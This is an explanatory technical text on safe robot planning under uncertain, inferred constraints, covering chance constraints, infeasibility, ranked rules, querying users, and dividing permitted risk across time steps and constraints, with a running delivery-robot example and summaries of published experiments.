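New evidence can move the agent's frontier, whereas changing the risk level only moves the agent along it. Suppose the delivery robot could learn whether the truth is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. With probability 0.95 it would learn that A or B is true, and could then take Medium with no risk of exceeding the cap. Otherwise it would wait, and on average it would earn 7.6. Without this information, it can avoid that risk only by waiting, which earns nothing.

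Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues observed a similar effect in Blocked Walker, where they trained agents at 80 per cent confidence with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. The violation rate eventually fell below 20 per cent in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. They suggest using this to decide whether there is enough data. If the policy earns too little reward at the required confidence, the designer can collect more demonstrations instead of lowering the confidence. The benefit levels off, however, and up to 20,000 demonstrations gave only a small improvement over 300.

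The trade-off also depends on where the demonstrations go, as the Gaussian-process tests showed, and on the form in which the agent receives information. Mootz and colleagues compared the classifier that could no longer detect the block with one whose image features came from training on safety labels. The table shows the percentage of safe actions each classifier rejected as the permitted share of hazards fell.

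| Hazardous actions let through, at most | Safe actions refused: planner's image features | Safe actions refused: features trained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

The two classifiers performed about equally at the loosest setting, so a comparison only there would have missed the difference. At the 0.2 per cent setting, the better features cut needless refusals by more than half. In complete runs at the 2 per cent setting, the ball reached 72 per cent of reachable goals with the better features and 39 per cent with the poorer ones. It also reached 72 per cent without any checks, but 48 per cent of all runs then ended in a collision, compared with 7 per cent with the better features. Almost all the reward lost with the poorer features was therefore avoidable.

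More caution can improve performance when a violation disrupts the task. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated robot placed an object in a container while unsure of some hidden properties of the situation. Raising its safety confidence level from 0.50 to 0.95 reduced the rate of unwanted contact from 27 per cent to zero and raised the success rate from 55 to 82 per cent. Each setting had only 11 trials, so the rise from six successes to nine could be chance. The experiment also did not test uncertainty about the constraint itself.

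A method can earn low reward because it failed to learn the task, rather than because it is safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares several methods on four simulated tasks, giving each method the same 40 human demonstrations per task. VICRL learns a distribution over constraints and uses its mean, while the paper's own method, SafeQIL, lowers the value of states that do not resemble the demonstrations. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

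| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

In the button and box tasks, the human demonstrator got a higher reward than both methods and incurred no cost. The methods were therefore far from the frontier between reward and safety, and better training could have improved both. In the goal task, VICRL had a lower reward and a higher cost than an agent with no constraint. Only the boundary task shows a clear trade-off between reward and safety.

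Papadopoulos and Vouros judge methods partly by how much they reduce constraint violations relative to the reward they lose. Percentages are a poor measure of lost reward because the zero point of reward is arbitrary. VICRL lost 172 per cent of the unconstrained agent's reward on the button task, but adding 100 to every reward would make the same loss 28 per cent.

### Choosing a risk level from the cost of harm

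A designer can work backwards from how bad a violation would be. Suppose that any breach does harm equal to H units of reward, whatever its size. The best option is then the one with the highest reward after subtracting H times the probability of a breach:

| Harm of a breach (H) | Best option | Chance constraint that gives the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13.3 | Short | δ of 0.20 or more |
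| 13.3 to 75 | Medium | 0.05 to just under 0.20 |
| 75 to 500 | Long | 0.01 to just under 0.05 |
| Above 500 | Wait | Below 0.01 |

The designer does not need an exact figure, since any harm between 75 and 500 leads to choosing Long. The table also shows what harm a given δ implies. A designer who sets δ to 0.10 because it is a round number has in effect put the harm of a breach at between 13.3 and 75 units of reward, and can ask whether that is reasonable.

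If harm grows with the size of the violation, the designer needs a penalty per unit of cost instead. Primal-dual training estimates this penalty, λ. At the best policy for a given cap, λ is the slope of the frontier, so loosening the cap by a small amount raises the achievable reward by about λ times that amount. The designer can train at several caps and choose the one where λ is close to the harm done by one unit of cost.

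A fixed penalty for violations and a risk limit can select different plans. If Medium's reward were 6 instead of 8, it would not be the best option at any value of H, because Short would be better when H is below about 26 and Long would be better when H is above that. A chance constraint with δ = 0.10 would still select Medium. In that case, a designer who can put a number on the harm would do better to subtract it from the reward directly. A risk limit is more useful when the designer has only a rough idea of the harm, or wants to cap the risk however large the reward is.

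The 70 to 80 per cent confidence that worked well in the simulated robot tasks is not a sensible default elsewhere, because violations in those simulations caused no real harm. For self-driving cars, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues suggest a high confidence level and give the example of learning a minimum following distance with 90 per cent confidence. There would still be up to a 10 per cent chance that the learned distance is too short, in which case the car would follow too closely on every journey.

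## What to do when no plan meets the required level of safety

Until now, the delivery robot could always wait at zero cost. Suppose instead that Wait has a cost of 1.5 under every hypothesis, perhaps because the robot is standing in a busy doorway, and that the cap is still 1.

| Option | Reward | Highest cost under any hypothesis | Probability of exceeding the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 4 | 0.20 |
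| Medium | 8 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Long | 5 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Wait | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

No option now satisfies every hypothesis. Neither a chance constraint with δ below 0.01 nor a CVaR limit on a tail smaller than 2 per cent has a solution. The robot must still act, and its choice depends on what it minimises. If it minimises the probability of breaking the limit, it takes Long. If it minimises the largest possible violation, it waits, which breaks the limit for certain but avoids a 1 per cent chance of breaking it by more.

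### How a planner runs out of options

Different hypotheses can rule out different routes until none is left. Suppose a robot must go through one of two corridors and does not know which one has a fragile floor. If its plan has to satisfy the constraints under both hypotheses, it can use neither corridor. A wider credible set makes this more likely. Randomising between the corridors can help if the limit is on expected cost, but with a limit of 1 it works only if crossing the fragile floor has a cost of at most 2.

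The delivery robot, by contrast, has no acceptable option if D is true. Its lowest possible cost under D is 1.5, which exceeds the cap. Better information could help only by showing that D is false.

A task can also be impossible without changes that nobody has approved. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a household robot that has to turn off a switch and might dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door on the way. The user has allowed some changes, forbidden others and not mentioned the rest, which the robot treats as forbidden. This may leave it no way to reach the switch. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, requires the robot to spend a minimum discounted time in states where it has achieved its goal. This rules out standing still, which the paper calls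 "trivially safe".

### Detecting that no plan exists

A linear program can settle the question exactly. The planner adds one variable z ≥ 0 to all the cost limits and solves

minimise z subject to C_h(π) ≤ d + z for every h in H

together with the flow equations. If the smallest z is 0, some policy meets every limit. If it is positive, none does, and z is the smallest possible worst-case excess.

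Linear-programming duality also supplies a proof that no plan exists. When the planner may randomise,

min over π of max over h of C_h(π) = max over w of min over π of Σₕ w_h C_h(π)

where the weights w_h are non-negative and add up to 1. The proof consists of weights under which even the cheapest policy has an average cost above the cap. If the fragile floor costs 4, equal weights on the two hypotheses give every choice of corridor an average cost of 2. For the delivery robot, putting all the weight on D gives a minimum of 1.5. In the corridors the proof needs both hypotheses, so learning which is true would restore a safe plan.

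Primal-dual training provides no such proof. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the Lagrange multiplier on cost tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint. If every policy exceeds the cap by at least m, each round adds at least m times the step size, and the multiplier grows without limit. Suppose the delivery robot trains against its highest cost with a step size of 1. It starts with Short, switches to Long when the multiplier reaches 3, and switches to Wait once the multiplier passes 10. The multiplier then keeps rising by 0.5 per round, while reward no longer affects the choice.

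*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warned that a large Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on a constraint, can make neural network training unstable. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the multiplier on an unsatisfied constraint kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept them bounded. For example, dividing the training objective by 1 + λ makes the weights on the reward and the constraint add up to 1 however large λ becomes. This stabilises training but cannot make an impossible constraint satisfiable. A growing multiplier is also a poor test of infeasibility, because it also grows while an agent is still learning a task that it will eventually manage.

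### The least likely breach or the smallest one

One fallback is to use the smallest δ for which a plan exists, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson's quadrotor planner did. Like any chance constraint, this suits prohibitions whose breaches are all about equally bad. With this fallback, the delivery robot would still take Long even if D made Long cost 200.

For complicated constraints, Chou and colleagues approximate this rule by minimum constraint removal. The planner draws a sample of possible constraints and looks for a path that violates as few as possible. If a path violates 3 of 100 independent draws, its estimated probability of violation is 3 per cent. The search can be slow, and *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (2023) proves that the problem remains NP-hard even when each obstacle overlaps only a constant number of others. Like other sampling methods,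 this one can also miss an improbable hypothesis. If no draw includes D, for example, Long looks completely safe.

Minimising z in the linear program gives the smallest worst-case excess instead. This makes sense when harm rises steeply with the size of a breach, or when the planner has little confidence in its probabilities. However, as with any worst-case rule, one improbable hypothesis can decide the choice. Here the robot gives up a reward of 5 because of D.

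A similar idea exists for obstacles. Hauser (2013), in *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning*, minimises how far obstacles must move to open a path, and demonstrates the method with up to a hundred obstacles. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, in *Locally optimal solutions to constraint displacement problems via path-obstacle overlaps*, first find a path through the obstacles and then move them out of its way. A robot that can push furniture could carry out such a plan. If the obstacle is only inferred, the displacement measures how wrong the inferred boundary would have to be for the path to be safe, so clipping the edge of a possible obstacle counts as less serious than crossing its middle.

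### Putting a price on the excess

A planner can also keep the variable z and subtract a penalty κz from the reward. For the delivery robot, the scores become 10 − 3κ for Short, 8 − 11κ for Medium, 5 − κ for Long and −0.5κ for Wait. The planner chooses Short if κ is below 2.5, Long if κ is between 2.5 and 10, and Wait if κ is above 10.

This approach is attractive because a high enough penalty still enforces the original limit whenever some plan can meet it. In the original example, where Wait had zero cost, any κ above 5 made the robot wait, just as the hard constraint did. With κ = 7, the robot would wait in that example and take Long in the new one. With κ below 5, it would break the limit in the original example even though it had a safe option.

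The result also depends on where the designer puts the slack. Suppose each hypothesis has its own excess, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. The expected excess is then 0.60 for Short, 0.55 for Medium, 0.01 for Long and 0.5 for Wait. Long beats Wait at every penalty because it has a higher reward and a lower expected excess.

The designer can instead set how far to relax each limit during training. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) does this for limits on forecasting errors, using a method from earlier work by Hounie and colleagues. It relaxes a limit until the penalty for a little more slack equals the resulting improvement in the main objective. If the penalty for slack z is κz²/2, the first bit of slack adds almost no penalty, so training relaxes every limit that holds back performance, including those it could have met. Such relaxation is reasonable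 for forecasting targets but not for prohibitions.

### Ranking the rules

Rules can conflict even when the agent knows all of them. A car behind a broken-down vehicle may have to leave its lane to make progress. Minimum-violation planning handles such cases by ranking the rules and breaking the less important ones first.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that must reach the goal without passing through an obstacle. Among the paths that do, it minimises rule violations in order of priority, then travel time. Staying off the pavement has the highest priority, followed by not crossing solid centre lines. The lowest class covers driving in the wrong direction, penalised by duration, and crossing dotted lines, with a fixed penalty per crossing. On a university campus in Singapore, a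 driverless golf cart used the method to overtake a stalled car by entering the oncoming lane and then returning to its own.

Their simulations also show that a planner may break a rule only because it has not searched long enough. In one case, the best path after 60 seconds had a violation score of 28.3 in the lowest class. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer path with a score of 1.6. Unlike the linear program, a sampling planner can fail to find an acceptable path even when one exists.

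Strict rankings are sensitive to tiny differences. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that violations of 3.005 and 100 would rank ahead of violations of 3.006 and 2, because the first number always decides. They therefore group violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can count as the same. In their overtaking example, collision has levels 0 to 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The single score

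32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

preserves the ranking, because the lower terms can never add up to 32. Passing the broken-down car and returning to the lane scores 5, staying in the lane scores 20, and a path that collides scores 48.

Ranking works well when people agree which rule matters more but cannot say by how much. It works less well when the rules are uncertain. Suppose the harm under D is damage to a floor, the harm from the delivery robot waiting is a blocked doorway, and the designer ranks floors above doorways. If the planner compares expected floor damage first, even a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the floor outweighs the certainty of blocking the doorway. To avoid this, the designer would have to set a probability below which the planner ignores the higher-ranked rule.

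### Asking before acting

An agent that has time can ask a person. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) assume that the robot already has one safe route and may ask a single question about k possible side effects to look for a better one. Suppose the safe route is worth 2, crossing the carpet is worth 10, and moving a box is worth 8. If the robot can ask about only one, a plain worst-case rule cannot choose between the questions, since the answer to either might be no. The researchers instead minimise maximum regret, the most the robot could lose by not having asked a different question. If the answer is no, asking about the carpet could mean missing a gain of 6 from the box, while asking about the box could mean missing a gain of 8 from the carpet, so the robot asks about the carpet.

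The 2020 paper drops the assumption of a known safe route. The robot solves its linear program twice, first treating every unknown side effect as forbidden and then as allowed. If the first program has a solution, the robot has a safe plan. If the second has no solution, no answer from the user could make a safe plan possible, so the robot stops and tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. Otherwise, it asks another question.

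Zhang, Durfee and Singh choose questions by finding irreducible infeasible sets. Each is a group of prohibitions that would block every plan on its own, but would no longer do so if any one of them were lifted. Suppose one route dirties carpets 1 and 2, and another dirties carpets 1 and 3. The irreducible sets are carpet 1 alone, and carpets 2 and 3 together. If the user allows carpet 1 with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6, asking about carpet 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average. Starting with the carpets most likely to be allowed takes 2.24. On small simulated grids with up to 14 carpets, their quick methods needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question when there were 14 carpets.

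A refusal is more useful if it identifies the obstacle. Li, Siva and colleagues use a motion planner that can prove a task is infeasible to explain why a robot could not complete a navigation task without intruding on someone's privacy. The person could then change the task or lift the restriction. But asking a person works only if they are available, know the answer and can reply in time.

### When inaction is not a safe default

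Reverting to a known policy avoids the delay. The designer can test the policy in advance, and the system keeps working at a familiar level. But a familiar policy may not be safe. For example, when the high-confidence training method of Chittepu and colleagues returns "No Solution Found", a developer may go back to the original language model, which may itself give harmful responses.

Doing nothing is the simplest baseline. It is safe in the household example because Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. This assumption does not hold in traffic. If a car on a bend keeps its steering wheel still, it leaves the road, and if it stops in a fast lane, the car behind may hit it. Handing over to a person may take too long, since a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres in ten seconds.

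A vehicle therefore needs a safe manoeuvre it can carry out from wherever it is. Halder and colleagues make their planner part of a sequence that ends with such a manoeuvre. The vehicle first looks for a path that satisfies every rule, then may try to repair one that does not. If this fails, perhaps because another driver has broken the rules, it looks for the path with the least serious violations. A remote operator or an automatic checker should approve that path. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

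### Whether a limit should give way

The main objection to automatic relaxation is that it defeats the purpose of having a limit. A designer who sets δ to 0.005 has decided that a probability of 0.01 is too high, yet the smallest-δ rule allows 0.01 when no plan has a lower probability, and would allow 0.20 under the same condition. An agent could also create its own emergencies by entering a narrow passage without checking for a way out and then treating the resulting violation as unavoidable. Reyes Castro and colleagues put reaching the goal before every ranked rule, so their vehicle would drive on the pavement if it found no other route.

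An agent already in motion, such as a car, will follow some path even when every path violates the safety limit. It is better to choose the least harmful path than to leave the outcome to whatever the software does when its solver fails. This does not justify starting a journey that has no acceptable plan. A delivery robot that has not left its charging station can stay there, and a designer can often relax the deadline or the goal before relaxing the safety limit.

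The designer can still restrict how far a limit is relaxed once an agent is moving. The designer can keep some rules fixed, such as the ban on driving through obstacles, and give the others a normal δ and a higher emergency ceiling. With values of 0.005 and 0.02, the delivery robot could take Long if it were already blocking the doorway, but never Short or Medium. If every option exceeds the emergency ceiling, the agent needs a last resort that the designer chose in advance.

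## Dividing the permitted risk among constraints and time steps

A designer usually sets one risk limit for a whole task, but a planner often checks each constraint separately at each step. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) illustrates the difference with a racing car. A limit on the chance of hitting the wall at each instant is easy to plan with, but the operator cares about the chance of a crash anywhere between start and goal. A planner can connect the two by dividing the limit for the whole task into small allowances, one for each constraint at each step.

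### The union bound

For any two events A and B,

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B)

Adding further events one at a time gives the same result for any number of steps:

Pr(violation at any step) ≤ Σₜ Pr(violation at step t)

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. It holds for any dependence between the events. If the allowances add up to at most δ, and the plan keeps each step within its allowance, the risk over the whole task is at most δ.

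The simplest method is to divide the risk evenly, so a limit of 10 per cent over 20 steps allows 0.5 per cent per step. If the error at each step is Gaussian, 0.5 per cent requires a safety margin of 2.58 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 if the planner could use the whole 10 per cent at one step. With 200 steps, the margin rises to 3.29.

The bound is only slightly conservative when violations are rare and independent. Twenty independent steps at 0.5 per cent each have a combined risk of 9.5 per cent, close to the permitted 10. An even split is wasteful mainly because many steps do not need their share. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes a way to reduce this waste without extra optimisation. To avoid a four-sided obstacle, a robot only has to stay beyond one of its sides at each step. Splitting 10 per cent evenly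 over four sides and 20 steps leaves 0.125 per cent for each, but the planner can assign zero risk to the three sides the plan does not rely on.

### Moving allowance to where the plan needs it

Suppose that 18 of the 20 steps cross open floor, each with a violation probability of 0.0001, and the other two pass through narrow doorways. The open steps use only 0.0018 of the 0.09 reserved for them. If the planner moves the unused risk to the doorways, each doorway gets about 0.049, and its margin falls from 2.58 to 1.65 standard deviations.

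Iterative risk allocation, the algorithm of Ono and Williams, makes such transfers automatically. It starts with an even split and finds the best plan under it. Some constraints are then tight, meaning that they hold the plan back, and others have slack. For each constraint with slack, the algorithm lowers the allowance δₜ towards the probability qₜ that the plan actually uses:

δₜ ← a δₜ + (1 − a) qₜ

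where a is between 0 and 1. It divides the freed allowance equally among the tight constraints, finds a new plan, and repeats until the plan stops improving. The plan never gets worse, because the old plan still satisfies the new allowances.

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on 237 random problems, in which a simulated vehicle had to stay between two limits for ten steps with a total failure probability of at most 0.05. They compared it with a method that uses a much looser ellipsoid-based bound and with particle control, which plans using random samples of the disturbance.

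| Method | Control effort | Computing time (seconds) | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 | 0.0378 |
| Ellipsoidal bound | 0.3502 | 0.05 | Below 0.00001 |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 | 0.0281 |

The ellipsoidal method used almost none of the permitted risk and needed nearly four times the effort. These results do not include an even split of the risk, but *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares one with iterative allocation. With a limit of 0.03, the true failure probability was far below the limit under the even split and very close to it under iterative allocation.

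The algorithm may stop before reaching the best division, and it needs an initial plan that satisfies every allowance. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) therefore changes the transfer rule for the planning phase, moving risk from constraints with slack to those that the current plan violates. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the union bound to split a joint constraint into individual ones.

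### Letting a policy decide when to take risks

A policy reacts to chance events, so the planner may not know in advance at which step a risk will be worth taking. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, avoid fixing an allowance for each step. They limit the expected number of steps in violation:

E[ Σₜ Iₜ ] ≤ δ

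where Iₜ is 1 if the agent violates the constraint at step t and 0 otherwise. By the union bound, the probability of any violation is then at most δ.

This limits the expected number of steps in violation, so the planner can use a primal-dual method, which sets a penalty for each such step and finds the best policy for that penalty by dynamic programming. Finding the right penalty typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. The resulting policy takes a risk in any state where the saving is greater than the expected penalty.

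Ono and colleagues developed the method for spacecraft, whose operators already work with such limits. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, operators compared the probability of a safe landing with thresholds of 91 and 96 per cent to decide whether to correct the rovers' course. In simulated Mars landings, the method handled four million states at each time step.

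The argument that the union bound is only slightly conservative here assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is not true for inferred constraints. With independence, the bound exceeds the true probability by an amount on the order of δ², which is small for a small δ.

### Why errors about a constraint repeat

The same hypothesis is true at every step of a task, just as it is across repeated deliveries in one building. Suppose a robot crosses the same region 20 times, and the region is forbidden with probability 0.05. Either every crossing is a violation or none is, so the probability of any violation is 0.05. The union bound overestimates this as 20 × 0.05 = 1.00, and treating the crossings as independent overestimates it as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

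Assuming independence can also underestimate the risk. If the robot instead crosses 20 different regions, and the evidence shows that exactly one of them is forbidden, it is certain to break the constraint.

| Plan | True probability of violation | Union bound | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross one doubtful region 20 times | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Cross 20 regions with unrelated constraints | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
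| Cross 20 regions, exactly one of them forbidden | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Every crossing in the table has the same 0.05 chance of being a violation, so the planner cannot determine which case it is in from the separate probabilities.

The error can change what the delivery robot does. Suppose Medium spends 20 steps in an area forbidden under C and D, and Long spends 20 steps in an area forbidden only under D. At δ = 0.10, Medium is acceptable because its total risk is 0.05. But the union bound sums the risk over steps, which gives 1.00 for Medium and 0.20 for Long, so a planner that uses it would reject both, wait and earn nothing. Iterative allocation would not help, because no division of 0.10 can cover risks that add up to 0.20.

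Random motion also produces correlated errors, since a robot that has drifted to one side is likely to still be there a moment later. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured the effect in simulation. For paths whose true collision probability was about 1 per cent, adding up the collision probabilities at the waypoints gave an average estimate of 22.67 per cent, and treating collisions at different waypoints as independent gave 20.35 per cent. Checking more waypoints made both estimates worse. As the number of waypoints grows, the sum increases without limit and the estimate that assumes independence approaches 1, whatever the true risk.

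Janson and colleagues note that such overestimates may have little effect on the plan when the errors are Gaussian, because moving slightly further from an obstacle cuts the collision probability sharply. The overestimate matters more when the extra clearance rules out a route. When a constraint is inferred, small adjustments may not help. For example, moving half a metre to the side does not reduce the risk if the obstacle might extend all the way to the wall.

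### Counting each hypothesis once

When the posterior is a short list of hypotheses, the planner can avoid the error by checking the whole path against each hypothesis and adding up the probabilities of those it violates, counting each once. Medium's risk is then 0.05, however many steps the robot spends in the area. For a continuous posterior, the Gaussian-process planner of Chou and colleagues calculates the same joint probability from the correlations between points.

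The planner can also calculate the risk step by step, as long as it conditions each step on the earlier ones. The first crossing of the doubtful region is safe with probability 0.95. If it was safe, the region is permitted and every later crossing is safe too, so the probability that all the crossings are safe is 0.95 × 1 × 1 × … = 0.95. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams derive a risk calculation for planning when part of the state is hidden. It applies here because the true constraint can be treated as a hidden part of the state that never changes.

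Finding the safest path is much harder than calculating the risk of a given one. Suppose a robot can reach a junction from the left, which is forbidden under hypothesis X with probability 0.06, or from the right, which is forbidden under hypothesis Y with probability 0.05. The only way on from the junction is also forbidden under X. The left route has a total risk of 0.06, but the right route has a total risk of 0.11 because it is forbidden if either hypothesis is true. An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the safer way to reach the junction, so it would discard the left route, which is the only one that meets a risk limit of 0.10.

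*Hardness of Motion Planning with Obstacle Uncertainty in 2 Dimensions* (Shimanuki and Axelrod) proves that this kind of problem is NP-hard, even if the planner starts with a graph that contains the solution. *Efficient Motion Planning under Obstacle Uncertainty with Local Dependencies* (Axelrod and Shimanuki, 2022) later identified a parameter that controls the difficulty, and its experiments suggest that this parameter is small in many practical problems.

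### Sampling whole hypotheses

If there are too many hypotheses to list, the planner can sample some of them and hold each one fixed for the whole path. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) does this for a drone carrying an uncertain load among obstacles of uncertain shape. Each sample has one load mass and one set of obstacles. The planner finds the worst violation along the path in each sample, then limits the CVaR of these worst values.

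They compared this planner with one that uses the union bound, optimises the allocation of risk and approximates the drone's position as Gaussian. Each cell gives the percentage of simulated flights that hit an obstacle, then the control effort.

| Risk level | Sampled hypotheses | Union bound with optimised allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% / 76.6 | 1.3% / 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% / 54.0 | 2.3% / 61.8 |
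| 20% | 8.4% / 48.3 | 3.9% / 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% / 46.0 | 6.0% / 50.7 |

At risk levels of 10 per cent and above, the sampling planner used more of the permitted risk than the union-bound planner and needed 9 to 13 per cent less effort. At 5 per cent, the union-bound planner used more of the permitted risk and needed less effort. This may be because the sampling planner had only 50 samples, so only two or three fell in the 5 per cent tail. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the union bound, because the planners also differ in their Gaussian approximation and risk measure.

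In a second test, a car had to keep its distance from a pedestrian whose tendency to give way was unknown but constant. This resembles planning with an inferred constraint. The sampling planner needed 3 to 7 per cent less effort than the union-bound planner at every risk level, and its violation rates stayed below the limits.

### Dividing risk among obstacles

A planner can keep the union bound but apply it to obstacles instead of time steps. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) defines an ε-shadow as a region that contains an entire uncertain obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the robot stays outside every obstacle's shadow, its total collision probability is at most the sum of the ε values. This bound does not depend on the path's length or on how many times the robot passes the same obstacle.

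To check a path, the algorithm enlarges each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the space the robot passes through, then adds up the corresponding ε values. A distant obstacle can have a huge shadow with a tiny ε, so it uses little of the risk limit. Equal shares would reserve as much risk for that obstacle as for one beside the path. The running time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas plain sampling needs a number of draws roughly proportional to 1/ε, so shadows are faster when the permitted risk is very small.

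The sum is still only an upper bound, because several obstacles can be larger than expected at once. Dividing the risk among complete hypotheses makes the sum exact, because only one hypothesis is true. The mixed-integer program for the chance constraint already does this. Once the program has used 0.05 of its limit on C and D, the plan can enter the area they forbid any number of times without using more of the limit.

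That is correct for the probability of a breach, but not for harm that accumulates. If every crossing damages a delicate floor again, a 0.05 chance of crossing at each of 20 steps gives an expected number of damaging crossings of 20 × 0.05 = 1. The designer cares about this sum, so a cap on expected cost or CVaR is more suitable than a limit on the probability of any violation.

### Joint and separate limits

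Separate limits on several constraints are easier to check than a joint limit, but they do not control the total risk. If five independent constraints each have a limit of 10 per cent, the probability of breaking at least one can reach 41 per cent, and it rises with each added constraint.

Constraints inferred from the same demonstrations are usually related. For example, if the demonstrator keeps some distance from every obstacle and the agent overestimates this distance, the agent will infer that all the obstacles are smaller than they are. A joint limit can account for this if each hypothesis specifies all the constraints together. A planner that keeps a separate posterior for each constraint doesn't represent this relationship and must use the union bound.

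A designer can also combine the two arrangements. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) allows several groups of constraints, each with its own limit on total risk, and divides each limit among the constraints in the group.

### Whether grave and minor prohibitions should share a limit

The main argument for a single limit is efficiency, because the planner can use the permitted risk wherever it gains the most and the designer does not have to guess how much each constraint will need. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* extends this idea to teams of agents that share one mission-wide limit. It allocates the risk by tâtonnement, the economists' term for adjusting a price until demand matches supply. A single limit also gives the operator one figure to understand, which Ono and Williams consider more natural than a separate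 figure for every constraint.

The same efficiency is a fault when violating some constraints is more serious than violating others. Suppose one plan has a reward of 9, an 8 per cent chance of scraping a wall and a 0.01 per cent chance of hitting a person. Another has a reward of 10, a 1 per cent chance of scraping a wall and a 5 per cent chance of hitting a person. Both meet a joint limit of 10 per cent, so the robot takes the second, which shifts risk from walls to people for one extra unit of reward. Separate limits of 10 per cent for walls and 0.1 per cent for people would rule out the second plan.

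Separate limits can also rule out a worthwhile trade-off. They would allow a plan with a 10 per cent chance of scraping a wall and a 0.09 per cent chance of hitting a person, but reject one with an 11 per cent chance of scraping the wall and no chance of hitting anyone. A designer who considers hitting a person 100 times as bad as scraping a wall could use a single weighted limit instead. The plans would then score 0.19 and 0.11, so the second would count as safer. However, the designer would have to decide how many scratches are as bad as one injury, which many would be reluctant to do. A weighted limit could also allow a higher chance of injury if the plan avoided enough scratches.

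A designer who will not set an exchange rate can let allowance move in only one direction. The robot could have a total limit of 10 per cent, of which at most 0.1 percentage points may come from the risk of hitting a person. Any unused part of that 0.1 can go towards scraping walls, but allowance for walls can never go towards hitting people. This rule would still reject the plan with an 11 per cent chance of scraping a wall. But hitting a person is serious enough that it is reasonable to lose an occasional good exchange in order to have a limit the planner cannot raise.

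## Whether a risk limit still holds after the agent learns more

An agent plans using the posterior it has at the start, but that posterior can change before the agent finishes. A decision rule is time consistent if a plan that is best at the start is still best, by the same rule, when its later steps arrive. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) loosely describes this as never having to question the initial strategy later. Maximising expected reward without a constraint is time consistent, but rules that limit the probability of violation or CVaR generally are not.

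### A warning sign on the way

Suppose the delivery robot takes Medium under a risk limit of δ = 0.10. Medium breaks the true limit under C and D, which have a total probability of 0.05. On the way, the robot may find tape across the floor. The tape is always there under C and D, and in 5.3 per cent of cases under A and B.

| What the robot sees | Probability | Probability of violation if it carries on |
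|---|---|---|
| Tape | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No tape | 0.90 | 0 |

The original limit allows the robot to carry on past the tape, because the risk calculated at the start is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05, which is below δ = 0.10. If the same limit is applied again when the robot reaches the tape, the robot must not carry on, because the risk is now 0.50, five times δ. This happens even though the robot's initial model already included the chance of seeing tape and what the tape would mean.

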